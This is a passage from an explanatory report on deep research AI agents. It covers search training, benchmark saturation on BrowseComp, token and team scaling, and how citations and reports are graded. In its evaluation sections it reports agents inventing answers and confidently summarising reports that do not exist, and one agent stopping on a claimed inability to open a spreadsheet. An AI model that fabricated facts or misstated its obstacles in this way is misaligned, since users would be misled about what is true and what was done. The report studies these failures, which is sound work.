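In Ai2's experiments, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time an attempt spent waiting for results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. Ai2 used the savings to allow longer practice, with up to 150 tool calls per attempt and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Some earlier open agents had trained with as few as 10 calls. If Search-R1 failed on BrowseComp because it never learned to keep searching, practice on long tasks is a plausible remedy.

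Researchers disagreed until recently about how well simulated practice carries over to the real web. Alibaba reported a "notable sim-to-real gap" in simulated search, which it attributed to how little of the web a local collection covers. It tested its methods in simulation and did the final training with real tools. The DR Tulu 2 paper found no gap, and its experiments suggest why earlier work did. With the same training questions, agents did better when the collection included pages fetched for likely searches than when they used a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

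Agents trained with a weaker retriever also searched more persistently and did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. A plausible explanation is that an agent whose first search usually succeeds never has to learn what to do when a search fails. BrowseComp-Plus had raised the opposite worry, that agents might be harder to train with BM25 because they would see fewer relevant documents.

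A language model can also replace the search engine by writing the results itself. VentureBeat reports that Alibaba researchers did this in a system called ZeroSearch. They estimated that 64,000 queries would cost $586.70 through a commercial search service and $70.80 with a model simulating the search engine.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model simulated invented worlds whose facts were consistent with each other but false in reality, and agents that trained in them got better at real search tasks. In a related experiment, the simulator added problems that agents rarely meet in ordinary use, and this raised their score on WideSearch, another search test, by 16.3 points.

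Training an agent on invented facts gives unusually clear evidence of what training adds. Those facts can't help it answer test questions about the real world, so any improvement must come from searching and reasoning better. If the agent trains on real pages instead, it may remember some of them, which could account for part of its higher score.

### BrowseComp near its ceiling

By September 2026 the leading models could answer about 91% of BrowseComp's questions. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%, using each model's best result at any effort setting. Less than a year and a half earlier, deep research scored 51.5%, so Astra made 82% fewer errors. Leaked answers may explain part of the rise, though Anthropic's corrections for newly found leaks lowered its models' scores by less than a point.

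The test can no longer rank the best models. Astra, Opus 5 and Sol are within 1.1 points of each other, or about 14 questions. With 1,266 questions and a score near 91%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.6 points either way. Nobody knows how many of the questions these models still miss have faulty or disputed answers, so a model at 91% may have little room left to improve.

The rise from 51.5% to 91.5% is still strong evidence that agents have become much better at tracking down obscure facts. They had browsers at the start and end of that period, so access to the web can't explain the rise. Stronger models, more training in search, better search engines and more work on each question could all have contributed. OpenAI's table gives only one BrowseComp score for each model, so it doesn't show how much each factor contributed. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with browsing on and off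 in 2025, but even that comparison is missing for the models that now lead.

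## The effect of more searching, more computation and more agents

A reasoning model without tools has only the question, what it learned in training and its own notes. It can think for longer, but it may just repeat the same reasoning. A search result or a program's output adds new information to the context window, which the model can reason about and which often leads to another search. So besides supplying facts, tools let a model make use of more test-time computation on a single question.

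*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing groups of agents with single models, proves a related result. Agents that all see the same text can't give one another any information about the answer that the text doesn't already contain, however long they talk. Talking can still help, because a model rarely gets everything out of a text at the first attempt, but any other extra computation can help too. The proof assumes that the agents get no information from outside the text, so it doesn't apply when they can search for more.

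### Higher limits on searches and tokens

OpenAI's first deep research agent had a higher pass rate on an internal set of expert-level tasks when it was allowed more tool calls, according to a chart OpenAI published with the agent. The extra work made the agent expensive to run. OpenAI called it very compute intensive and at first offered it only on its Pro plan, with up to 100 queries a month.

Repeating the whole task adds a few points but takes much more computation. On GAIA, the test of real-world questions, the agent scored 67.4% with one attempt at each question and 72.6% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The gain was larger on the hardest questions, where the score rose from 47.6% to 58.0%.

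A higher limit is no use to an agent that stops early. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool and a page reader, and varied how often it could use each one on BrowseComp. They measured cost in money, so that tokens and tool calls could go into one sum:

cost per question = token charges + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call)

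| Set-up | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Standard agent | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Standard agent | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Agent told what it has left | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The standard agent made fewer than twice as many searches when given ten times the allowance. It usually stopped because it thought it had the answer or because it was stuck. Adding a short note after each tool result, stating how many calls the agent had used and had left, improved accuracy as much as the larger allowance did and cost less. Differences of 2 points are not much bigger than the variation between runs. But the note raised the score in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, so the whole pattern is unlikely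 to be due to chance.

Even with 100 calls and the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 14.6%, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research. OpenAI had trained its agent to keep browsing, which may be why a higher limit helped it much more.

Anthropic found a similar difference between its models when it raised the limit on total tokens from 1 million to 10 million per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve on BrowseComp, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did. Opus 4.6 stopped well short of the limit on most questions, and the extra tokens helped substantially only on very hard ones. When the two Opus models used the same number of tokens on average, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher, so most of its lead can't have come from using more tokens.

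Opus 4.6 also scored higher on BrowseComp with its separate thinking mode switched off. On this test, at least, using tokens to search and read seems to have helped more than using them for long private reasoning.

In July 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment with Opus 5, again from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and plotted accuracy against average cost per question. Opus 5 was more accurate than any other Claude model at a given cost. The comparison slightly favours Opus 5, because Anthropic ran it at an unreleased effort setting and the older models at their standard maximum.

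### Teams of agents

A single agent runs its searches mostly in sequence, while several agents can divide them up, each with its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, gives the example of finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent split the job among helpers and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly and failed.

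On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so if Opus 4 alone had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. The programmer Willison (2025) had seen little reason to run several prompts at once when one careful prompt is usually enough, but the account convinced him.

A single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents uses about 15 times as many, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*. Anthropic thought teams were worth the expense only for valuable tasks that split into independent parts, which most coding tasks do not.

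For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested different combinations of lead and helpers on difficult search questions. In the teams, only the helpers could search:

| Lead | Helpers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, working alone | None | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, a small model | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

The choice of lead mattered more than the choice of helpers. The team led by Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.5 alone. Anthropic doesn't report costs for this test, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from dividing the work well and how much came from doing more work.

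Anthropic's Opus 5 experiments, which include costs, tested teams of five and ten agents. Every agent saw the full question, had the same tools and could message the others, and one agent coordinated the work and submitted the answer. The team of ten scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent, with about a third fewer errors. A different design, in which the lead agent could create any number of helpers, gained 2.8 points.

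The team of ten was also 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens. Anthropic calculated this speed instead of timing the runs. It divided each agent's tokens by fixed reading and writing speeds, added the time its tools took, and used the slowest agent's total as the team's time. The team of five was 5.6 times faster than the single agent, so the second five agents saved little time. Five agents can be more than five times as fast as one because each had a limit of 1 million tokens, while the single agent could use up to 10 million.

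Ten agents with 1 million tokens each have the same total allowance as that single agent, but the team cost more. A single agent usually stops long before its limit, while ten agents all start work at once. The 3.1 points may therefore reflect higher spending as much as teamwork. Anthropic used a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 for these runs and advises readers to compare the scores with each other, not with the model's published results.

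A team of agents also reads more pages, so it has more chances to find a leaked answer. When Anthropic improved its leak check for Opus 4.6, most of the newly flagged answers came from the team's runs.

Other developers also run several agents at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and a team at OpenAI that contributed to the company's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many such systems relied on elaborate prompts, and Epoch AI expected developers to start training agents to cooperate. If they do, comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent will reflect that training as well as the extra work.

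### What the link between tokens and scores can show

Anthropic's June 2025 account reports that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in BrowseComp scores, a figure people often cite as evidence for using more computation. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share to 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

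The analysis doesn't show that tools caused the gain, because all the agents could browse and there was no group without tools to compare them with. As with OpenAI's chart of tool calls, using more tokens means both reading more pages and reasoning for longer, so the 80% figure doesn't show which of the two helped.

The percentage of variance that tokens explain also depends on which set-ups the analysis covers. Suppose each doubling of tokens adds 5 points and using the better of two models adds 10. If a developer tests both models at seven budgets, each double the last, tokens explain 80% of the variance. If it tests them at only the three smallest budgets, tokens explain 40%, even though each doubling still adds 5 points.

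In this invented example, changing the model helps twice as much as doubling the tokens, even though tokens explain 80% of the variance. Anthropic's results were somewhat similar. The Decoder reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Managing a long record

An agent can use a large budget well only if its context window doesn't fill up with old search results, which can also distract the model. Anthropic compared some remedies using Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

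One remedy is to delete old results from the record. Anthropic's scaffold could keep only the three most recent results from each tool. Another remedy is a memory tool, which lets the agent write notes outside its context window and reread them later. A further tool lets the agent open a fresh window and continue from its notes.

| Model | Old results deleted | Old results deleted, with memory | Gain in points |
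|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 67.6% | 72.9% | 5.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4% | 67.2% | 6.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 54.7% | 2.2 |

The model, search tool and documents were the same in both columns, so the gains came from how the scaffold handled the record. The smallest model gained least, perhaps because it was worse at selecting what to record. Memory also lets an agent continue after its context window is full, up to a total of 1 million tokens in Anthropic's configuration, so some of the improvement may come from the agent doing more work.

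Each score comes from a single run, and small changes elsewhere in the evaluation can also affect it. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers with its own grading instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%, about half as much as Opus 4.5 gained from memory.

### Searching by program

In the ordinary loop, the model reads each result before it requests the next, but many of these steps don't need a decision. If a model has to find the same figures for four American states, it can plan most of the searches in advance. It can then write one program that runs them together, merges the results, opens the best pages, saves their full text to files, and prints only the relevant passages.

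*OPENSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library for working this way, which Perplexity had proposed under the name Search as Code. In one recorded run, the agent had to collect six monthly labour statistics for Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi from January to June 2024. Its first program searched for all the data series in a batch. After looking at the sources, the agent wrote a second program that downloaded the data from two official databases and extracted the figures. The result was a table of 24 rows, one for each state and month.

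Leaving the model out of the routine steps saves computation. The model still has to choose the searches, evaluate the sources and identify what is missing, but it doesn't have to read every page in full or generate a new request for each one.

The evidence that filtering helps accuracy comes mainly from Anthropic, which tested its February 2026 search tools with and without it. Anthropic's *Aumentare la precisione e l'efficacia delle ricerche sul web* (2026), the Italian edition of the announcement, gives BrowseComp scores and results on DeepSearchQA, a test in which the agent must find a complete list of answers:

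| Model | BrowseComp, no filtering | BrowseComp, filtering | DeepSearchQA, no filtering | DeepSearchQA, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Filtering added 11 points on average while the models read 24% fewer tokens, so more computation is unlikely to explain the gain. The models could access the web in both conditions, but with filtering they could use their programming ability to keep irrelevant text out of the context window. This looks like unhobbling, and the stronger model gained slightly more on both tests. Training may also have contributed, since Anthropic had been training its models to write code for years.

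Reading less didn't always make the search cheaper. AI developers charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads, and the model has to write the filtering programs. When Anthropic weighted the tokens by price, costs fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6. Anthropic has still made this way of searching the default in its newer tools, according to its developer documentation.

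OpenSaC's test produced savings but no clear gain in accuracy. The team gave the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, either the search function built into OpenAI's coding agent Codex or the OpenSaC library:

| Test | Search method | Score | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Built-in | 82.2% | 473 seconds | 14.3 cents |
| BrowseComp | OpenSaC | 85.2% | 330 seconds | 9.1 cents |
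| WideSearch | Built-in | 60.6% | 767 seconds | 18.6 cents |
| WideSearch | OpenSaC | 59.8% | 540 seconds | 16.3 cents |

The BrowseComp result comes from 169 questions. OpenSaC correctly answered 14 that the built-in search got wrong, and the reverse happened on 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time savings, about 30% on both tests, are more convincing. The cost savings are harder to judge because the figures exclude search providers' fees, which could be higher for a program that sends many searches at once.

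The team started with 200 BrowseComp questions and removed 31 (more than 15%) because the agent had seen leaked answers in at least one condition. Leaked answers may therefore contribute substantially to unfiltered BrowseComp scores from late 2026.

### Tools and plain reasoning at equal cost

A fair comparison between using tools and thinking for longer has to hold cost equal. On Chartography and BenchCAD, the tests with charts and machine parts, Opus 5 scored significantly higher with tools at the same or lower cost. Anthropic concluded that using tools is generally a cheaper way to spend test-time computation than longer reasoning alone.

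That conclusion is well supported for images, but neither test included web search, so the results don't show whether web search is also good value.

The measured benefit of using a team of agents can depend heavily on what the team is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed a study by Choi and colleagues in which five copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and tried again. Across 14 combinations of model and test, the debate averaged 71.5%, which was 4.5 points above a single attempt (67.0%) but 3.2 points below a vote among the five first answers (74.7%). The improvement over a single attempt came from making several attempts, and the debate itself lowered the score.

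The vote was also much cheaper than the debate. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the number of separate answers that would use the same tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of the tokens in one ordinary attempt that the model writes itself. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 20. An equal-cost comparison would have allowed 20 votes, not five.

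A fair test of tools would give the model without tools the same budget, used in the most effective way. If an answer with tools costs 20 cents and one without them costs 2 cents, the model without tools should get either ten attempts and a vote among the answers or a much longer period of reasoning, whichever works better. The evaluator should choose between these on separate questions, because choosing on the test itself would inflate that model's score.

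The test must also match the resources each side uses, because systems with equal limits can still use different amounts. *PACE* lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. A test can't equalise all six, since a plain model makes no tool calls, so the evaluator has to name the ones that count before seeing any results. The evaluator can credit a gain to the tools only if the plain model used at least as much of each named resource. The tools added nothing if a plain model does just as well without using more of any of those resources.

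Even token use is hard to match between systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with a chain of agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched the thinking budgets requested rather than the tokens used, because the provider's token counts proved unreliable. At a budget of 100 tokens, the chain scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%, but the chain also wrote 527 visible words per question, compared with 138 for the single agent. At budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent scored higher.

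An evaluator would need to test several budgets, since tools may be poor value on a one-cent budget and excellent value on a one-dollar budget. A model without tools should be able, in principle, to answer the questions. Someone also has to check the runs for leaked answers, which help only the model with a browser.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 on HLE come close to meeting these conditions. The company plotted accuracy against average cost at every effort level, both with search and code and without them, using the same questions and the same 1-million-token limit. It also checked the runs that used tools for leaks. Anthropic used the charts to compare Claude models with each other. To compare tools with plain reasoning, the charts would also need results from a model without tools that uses its budget for repeated attempts and a vote, and a way to separate the effect of search from that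 of code.

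## How accurate and complete the reports are

A research report may contain hundreds of statements and dozens of links, and it can fail in more ways than an answer on HLE or BrowseComp, which is either right or wrong. It may state something false, cite a page that doesn't support the claim, miss an important source, combine its findings badly, or express more confidence than the evidence justifies. A test for one of these failures can easily miss the others. For example, checking whether each sentence is true won't reveal that the report leaves out half of what the reader needed.

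### Invented answers about people

OpenAI measured false statements with PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 categories of facts about people. OpenAI reports that deep research answered 86% of the questions correctly and invented an answer to 13%. The figures for o1 were 55% and 20%. If every question counts as correct, invented or unanswered, the results imply the last two columns of this table:

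| Model | Correct | Invented | Unanswered | Invented, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 63% | 41% |
| Deep research | 86% | 13% | 1% | 13% |

Deep research answered almost every question and still made up the fewest answers. OpenAI found that the agent's measured hallucination rate of 13% was an overestimate, because some of the official answers were out of date. In one case, the agent correctly listed more children of a well-known person than the answer key did.

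Facts about people are often easy to look up, so PersonQA suits an agent with a browser. OpenAI relied on search to reduce invented answers, but it gives no PersonQA score for the same model with browsing off. Some of the improvement over o1 may therefore come from the stronger model.

Answering nearly every question is a weakness when the evidence doesn't support an answer. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Deep research got 63% of these right, compared with 96% for o1. The earlier o1-preview also scored 63%, so the problem isn't specific to research agents. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that deep research was weak at judging sources and expressing uncertainty.

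### What the errors look like

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 900 questions, many of which ask for a complete list. It describes three failures by the two best systems.

One question was which non-Mediterranean EU country transported the least freight in 2022 by air, sea, inland waterway, rail and road combined. Google's Gemini Deep Research found the right candidates but not all the figures, so it estimated the tonnages and ranked the countries incorrectly. It labelled the totals as estimates, which would have warned a careful reader.

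Another question was about the punctuality of American airports. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data, replied that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. Google's agent found the same spreadsheet, went on to other sources, and got part of the answer.

The last question asked which botanists with papers in one section of the Sherardian Library had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but failed to remove the professors from it.

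*From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cases of unwarranted confidence. The researchers asked 16 systems to explain the main arguments of reports that don't exist, such as a Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. Google's agent passed only 8.7% of these questions.

A bad citation is harder to spot. Suppose a report says a drug helped 40% of patients and links to a page that describes how the trial worked but gives no results. The claim could still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the link.

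### Whether the citations support the claims

To measure this, an auditor has to compare each statement with the pages it cites. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, split answers into separate statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources actually supported it. Citation accuracy is then

citations that support their statement / all citations

In one audit, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. At those rates, in a report with 50 citations, 10 to 30 would not support the sentence they're attached to.

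The audit also found many statements that none of the listed sources supported. These may still be true, since the model may have remembered them correctly from training, but the reader can't tell from the report. Deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, and some cited their sources thoroughly. But on debate questions, they still tended to present one side.

Another early test, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, 2026), has 100 doctoral-level questions in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. It scores reports with two automatic measures. One compares the report with a reference report, using criteria adapted to the question. The other counts the citations that support their claims and calculates citation accuracy, the share of all citations that do. The count matters because an agent could get perfect accuracy by citing one page correctly and leaving every other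 claim unsourced.

Two of the three open-source agents that *DREAM* (2026) tested rarely linked a claim to a particular source, and as a result scored only 4.78 and 1.03 on its citation measure. Yet one of the two, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 55.09 for factuality, well above the 44.64 of an agent that ran on GPT-5, so poor citation doesn't always mean poor factual accuracy. Tongyi may not have learned to cite because its developers trained it largely on questions with short answers.

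### Sources that the agents miss

A reader can check the sources in a report, but is unlikely to notice the ones that are missing. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured these omissions using 72 highly cited surveys of language model research. It gave seven agents each survey's topic and compared the papers they found with the 3,815 papers that the experts who wrote the surveys had cited and sorted into categories.

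| Agent | Experts' papers that the agent found | Agent's papers that were on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% |

OpenAI's agent found about 11 of the 53 papers in a typical survey. In a later test of three current agents, the best found 25.1% of the papers. The newer agents found more papers mainly because they listed more, so a smaller share of their lists matched the experts' choices.

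These scores overstate how badly the agents did. A survey's reference list depends partly on its authors' taste and connections, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the same papers a second expert would have chosen. In the last column, a paper published after the survey also counts against the agent, even if it is relevant. Still, an agent that finds 3% or 4% of the papers specialists consider central has probably missed much of the field.

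Zhang and colleagues also gave language models the experts' papers and asked them to sort the papers into a hierarchy of topics, which tests synthesis without search. GPT-5.6 Sol made 28 categories on average, while the experts made 14, and 44% of its categories contained a single paper. Every model's hierarchy had fewer levels than the experts'.

It is less clear how far the models are behind people. On one measure of grouping, the models agreed with the published surveys more (36%) than two human annotators agreed with each other (23%). But on a measure that compares the path of topics leading to each paper and adjusts for the number of levels, people did better on all ten surveys tested, by 13 points on average.

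Questions with a definite list of answers avoid the problem of taste. DeepSearchQA scores each list with two fractions:

precision P = correct items given / all items given

recall R = correct items given / all correct items

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a question has ten correct answers, and an agent lists nine items, of which eight are correct. Its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.84. These scores are fairly high even though the list includes one wrong item and omits two correct ones. DeepSearchQA therefore also reports how often the list is exactly right.

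| System | Exactly right | Nothing right | All correct items, plus wrong ones | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 76.9% |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 44.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 50.7% | 4.2% | 40.2% |

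Google's agent gave the exact list 9.5 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Pro, the model it runs on. Gupta and colleagues conclude that complete answers require an agent's repeated searching. But they don't state which tools the models without an agent had, so better web access could also explain part of the gap. GPT-5 did much better than OpenAI's older agent, which suggests that a newer model can matter more than a product built for research.

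### How a model grades a report

Most reports have no answer key, so evaluators write a rubric for each task and have another language model apply it. Perplexity's test *DRACO* (2026) has 100 tasks based on real requests to the company's own agent. The requests came from cases where the user had seemed unhappy with the answer. Experts wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. The rubrics average 39 criteria, about half of them on facts.

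The judge reads the report and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a mistake. The score is

sum of the weights of all met criteria / sum of the positive weights

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100%. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 10, 10 and 5 points and a penalty of 10 for a particular error. A report that meets the first two criteria and makes the error scores (20 − 10) / 25, or 40%. In medicine, DRACO's penalty for dangerous advice can be as large as 500 points, enough to reduce any report's score to zero.

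| Criteria | Perplexity's agent (Opus 4.6) | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI deep research (o3) | Opus 4.6 with search and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 67.9% | 54.9% | 51.4% | 57.9% |
| Breadth and depth | 66.0% | 59.9% | 51.4% | 57.3% |
| Presentation | 90.3% | 87.1% | 63.2% | 73.8% |
| Citations | 64.6% | 51.5% | 45.8% | 56.2% |

All four systems scored highest for presentation, so a report's polish is a poor guide to its accuracy.

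A factual accuracy score of 67.9% reflects omissions as well as errors, so it doesn't mean that a third of the statements are false. Nearly all the factual criteria name something the report should state, and a report loses the same points for leaving it out as for getting it wrong. A false statement that the rubric's writers did not foresee may not lower the score. Rubrics are therefore good at finding omissions, while audits such as DeepTRACE, which start from what the report contains, are better at finding unsupported claims.

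The choice of judge also matters. *DRACO* graded the same reports with three different models:

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent (Opus 4.6) | 50.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity's agent (Opus 4.5) | 43.3% | 67.2% | 70.3% |
| Opus 4.6 with search and code | 42.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
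| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 31.7% | 52.1% | 49.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search and code | 31.9% | 46.7% | 58.7% |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 25.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

Changing the judge moved a system's score by 17 to 27 points. The order of the top four stayed the same, but OpenAI's o3 agent and Opus 4.5 swapped places. Opus 4.6 beat Google's agent by 0.8 points with the Gemini judge and by 8.7 with the Claude judge. A judge may favour reports from related models, though GPT-5.2 as a judge did not favour OpenAI's agents. Scores from different judges can't be compared, and a small lead under one judge may mean little.

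Perplexity's agent came first on DRACO, a test that Perplexity designed. The company made the test harder for its own agent by sending tasks back for revision if the agent scored above 90%. But *DRBench Pro* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 agent covered more of the required material than a Perplexity agent did, and TaxoBench also put OpenAI's agent well ahead. The tests may have used different versions of Perplexity's agent, so these results don't necessarily contradict DRACO's, but no single test settles which product is best.

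In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked how often a judge is right. Two or three experts applied the rubrics to 20 reports, a total of 402 criteria. They initially disagreed on 65 criteria (16%) and settled these by discussion. The best of 11 judge set-ups matched the experts' decisions 84% of the time. Consistent grading is weak evidence of accurate grading, because another set-up gave the same verdict on 99% of the criteria when it graded the reports three times but was right only 76% of the time.

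Errors by the judge can hide how good a report is. If the judge is wrong with probability e on every criterion, a report that truly meets a share p of them will score, on average,

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With e = 0.16, a perfect report would score 84%, and a score of 63% would correspond to a true share of about 70%. These figures are rough, because a real judge may be too strict more often than too lenient. Random errors affect rankings less, since they tend to cancel out over many tasks. When people ranked the reports of seven systems, their ranking closely matched the ranking by rubric score.

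An average score can also hide how few reports are fully correct. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on legal tasks with a fixed set of documents and a median of 56 criteria per task. The model met 93.7% of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 23.6% of the tasks. The second figure would matter more to a lawyer who needs every clause right.

Some researchers doubt that rubrics can be objective. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that the measures for open-ended reports depend on their designers' experience and knowledge. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) offers an alternative, which is to ignore style and grade only the substantive claims. Its 100 tasks include finding all the papers that use a given dataset. This approach makes grading more objective, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes a useful report from a list of findings.

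### What has improved since 2025

The best evidence comes from tests that give older and newer systems the same questions. On DeepSearchQA, OpenAI's 2025 agent got nothing right on 20.1% of the questions, against 10.0% for Google's December 2025 agent. AllThings.How later listed an F1 of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, against 66.5% for the OpenAI agent. Part of that gain comes from the set-up, since Opus 4.6 had scored 77.3% when Anthropic tested its new search tools.

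Full reports have improved too, but they remain incomplete. Wang and colleagues' LifeSearch test has 203 everyday and professional tasks in Chinese and English, with 4,014 criteria. In August 2026 they ran 12 models on it, all with the same scaffold, search engine, page reader and code tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%. The other ten scored below 50%, and even GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on a fifth of the tasks.

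Opus 5 scored 14 points higher than Opus 4.8 with the same tools. It averaged 39 steps per task, compared with 12 for Opus 4.8, so part of the gain may come from doing more work. Across the 12 models, those that took more steps tended to score higher. GLM-5.3 wrote about as many tokens as Opus 5 but scored 7 points lower, so writing more was not enough by itself to match Opus 5's score.

The errors that remain are often omissions. Wang and colleagues found fluent reports that covered the broad topic but left out figures, dates or sources the user had asked for. Some agents gave current figures when the question specified an earlier date. Others asked the user a question and stopped, a failure partly caused by the test, which had nobody to reply.

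*DRACO* suggests that stronger models now do some of what special research scaffolds used to do. Perplexity's agent, running on Opus 4.5, scored 20.5 points higher than Opus 4.5 with ordinary search and code tools. With Opus 4.6, the lead was 10.7 points. The lead also shrank with the other two judges. Perplexity's agent read only about 15% more text than Opus 4.5 but wrote more than twice as much, so some of the earlier lead may have come from longer reasoning or reports.

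The evidence on citations is weaker. The best citation score in *DRACO* is 19 points above that of OpenAI's 2025 agent, but the citation criteria mainly concern whether a report cites the right primary documents. None of these later tests repeats DeepTRACE's check of each link on the same systems, so it isn't clear how much citation accuracy has changed from the earlier range of 40% to 80%.

### Whether search prevents invention

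Liu and colleagues compared plain reasoning models, models with search and deep research agents on 296 difficult questions, many of them about finance. GPT-5 marked each answer as right or wrong, and experts then reviewed the marks. The best system, Grok's deep research agent, averaged 19.9%. The paper's summary chart puts some scores under the wrong type of question, so the averages below use its results for individual tasks:

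| Task | Five plain models | Five models with search | Six deep research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the author of a passage and count their activity on GitHub on one day | 1.6% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Identify a fund manager from obscure rankings and find a past employer | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Find and rank every item within a narrow numerical range | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Rank items by one figure and calculate statistics from another | 0% | 6.5% | 11.7% |
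| Recognise that a report does not exist | 53.9% | 33.9% | 31.9% |
| Recognise that two documents can't be compared as asked | 2.0% | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| Recognise that some documents lack the requested figure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all types of question | 7.4% | 6.8% | 10.1% |

The agents did best on most of the tasks that required finding information, though they still failed nearly all of them. In one example from the GitHub task, a system had to find the author of a sentence about file permissions, identify that person's account, and count its contributions on 1 March 2025, of which there were six. Perplexity's agent scored highest on the GitHub task, with 24%.

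Plain models did better at recognising reports that don't exist. The same pattern appears within each company that had both a plain model and a deep research agent in the test:

| Company | Plain model | Model with search | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 95.7% | 52.2% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI | 60.9% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 34.8% | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| Google (Gemini) | 30.4% | – | 8.7% |

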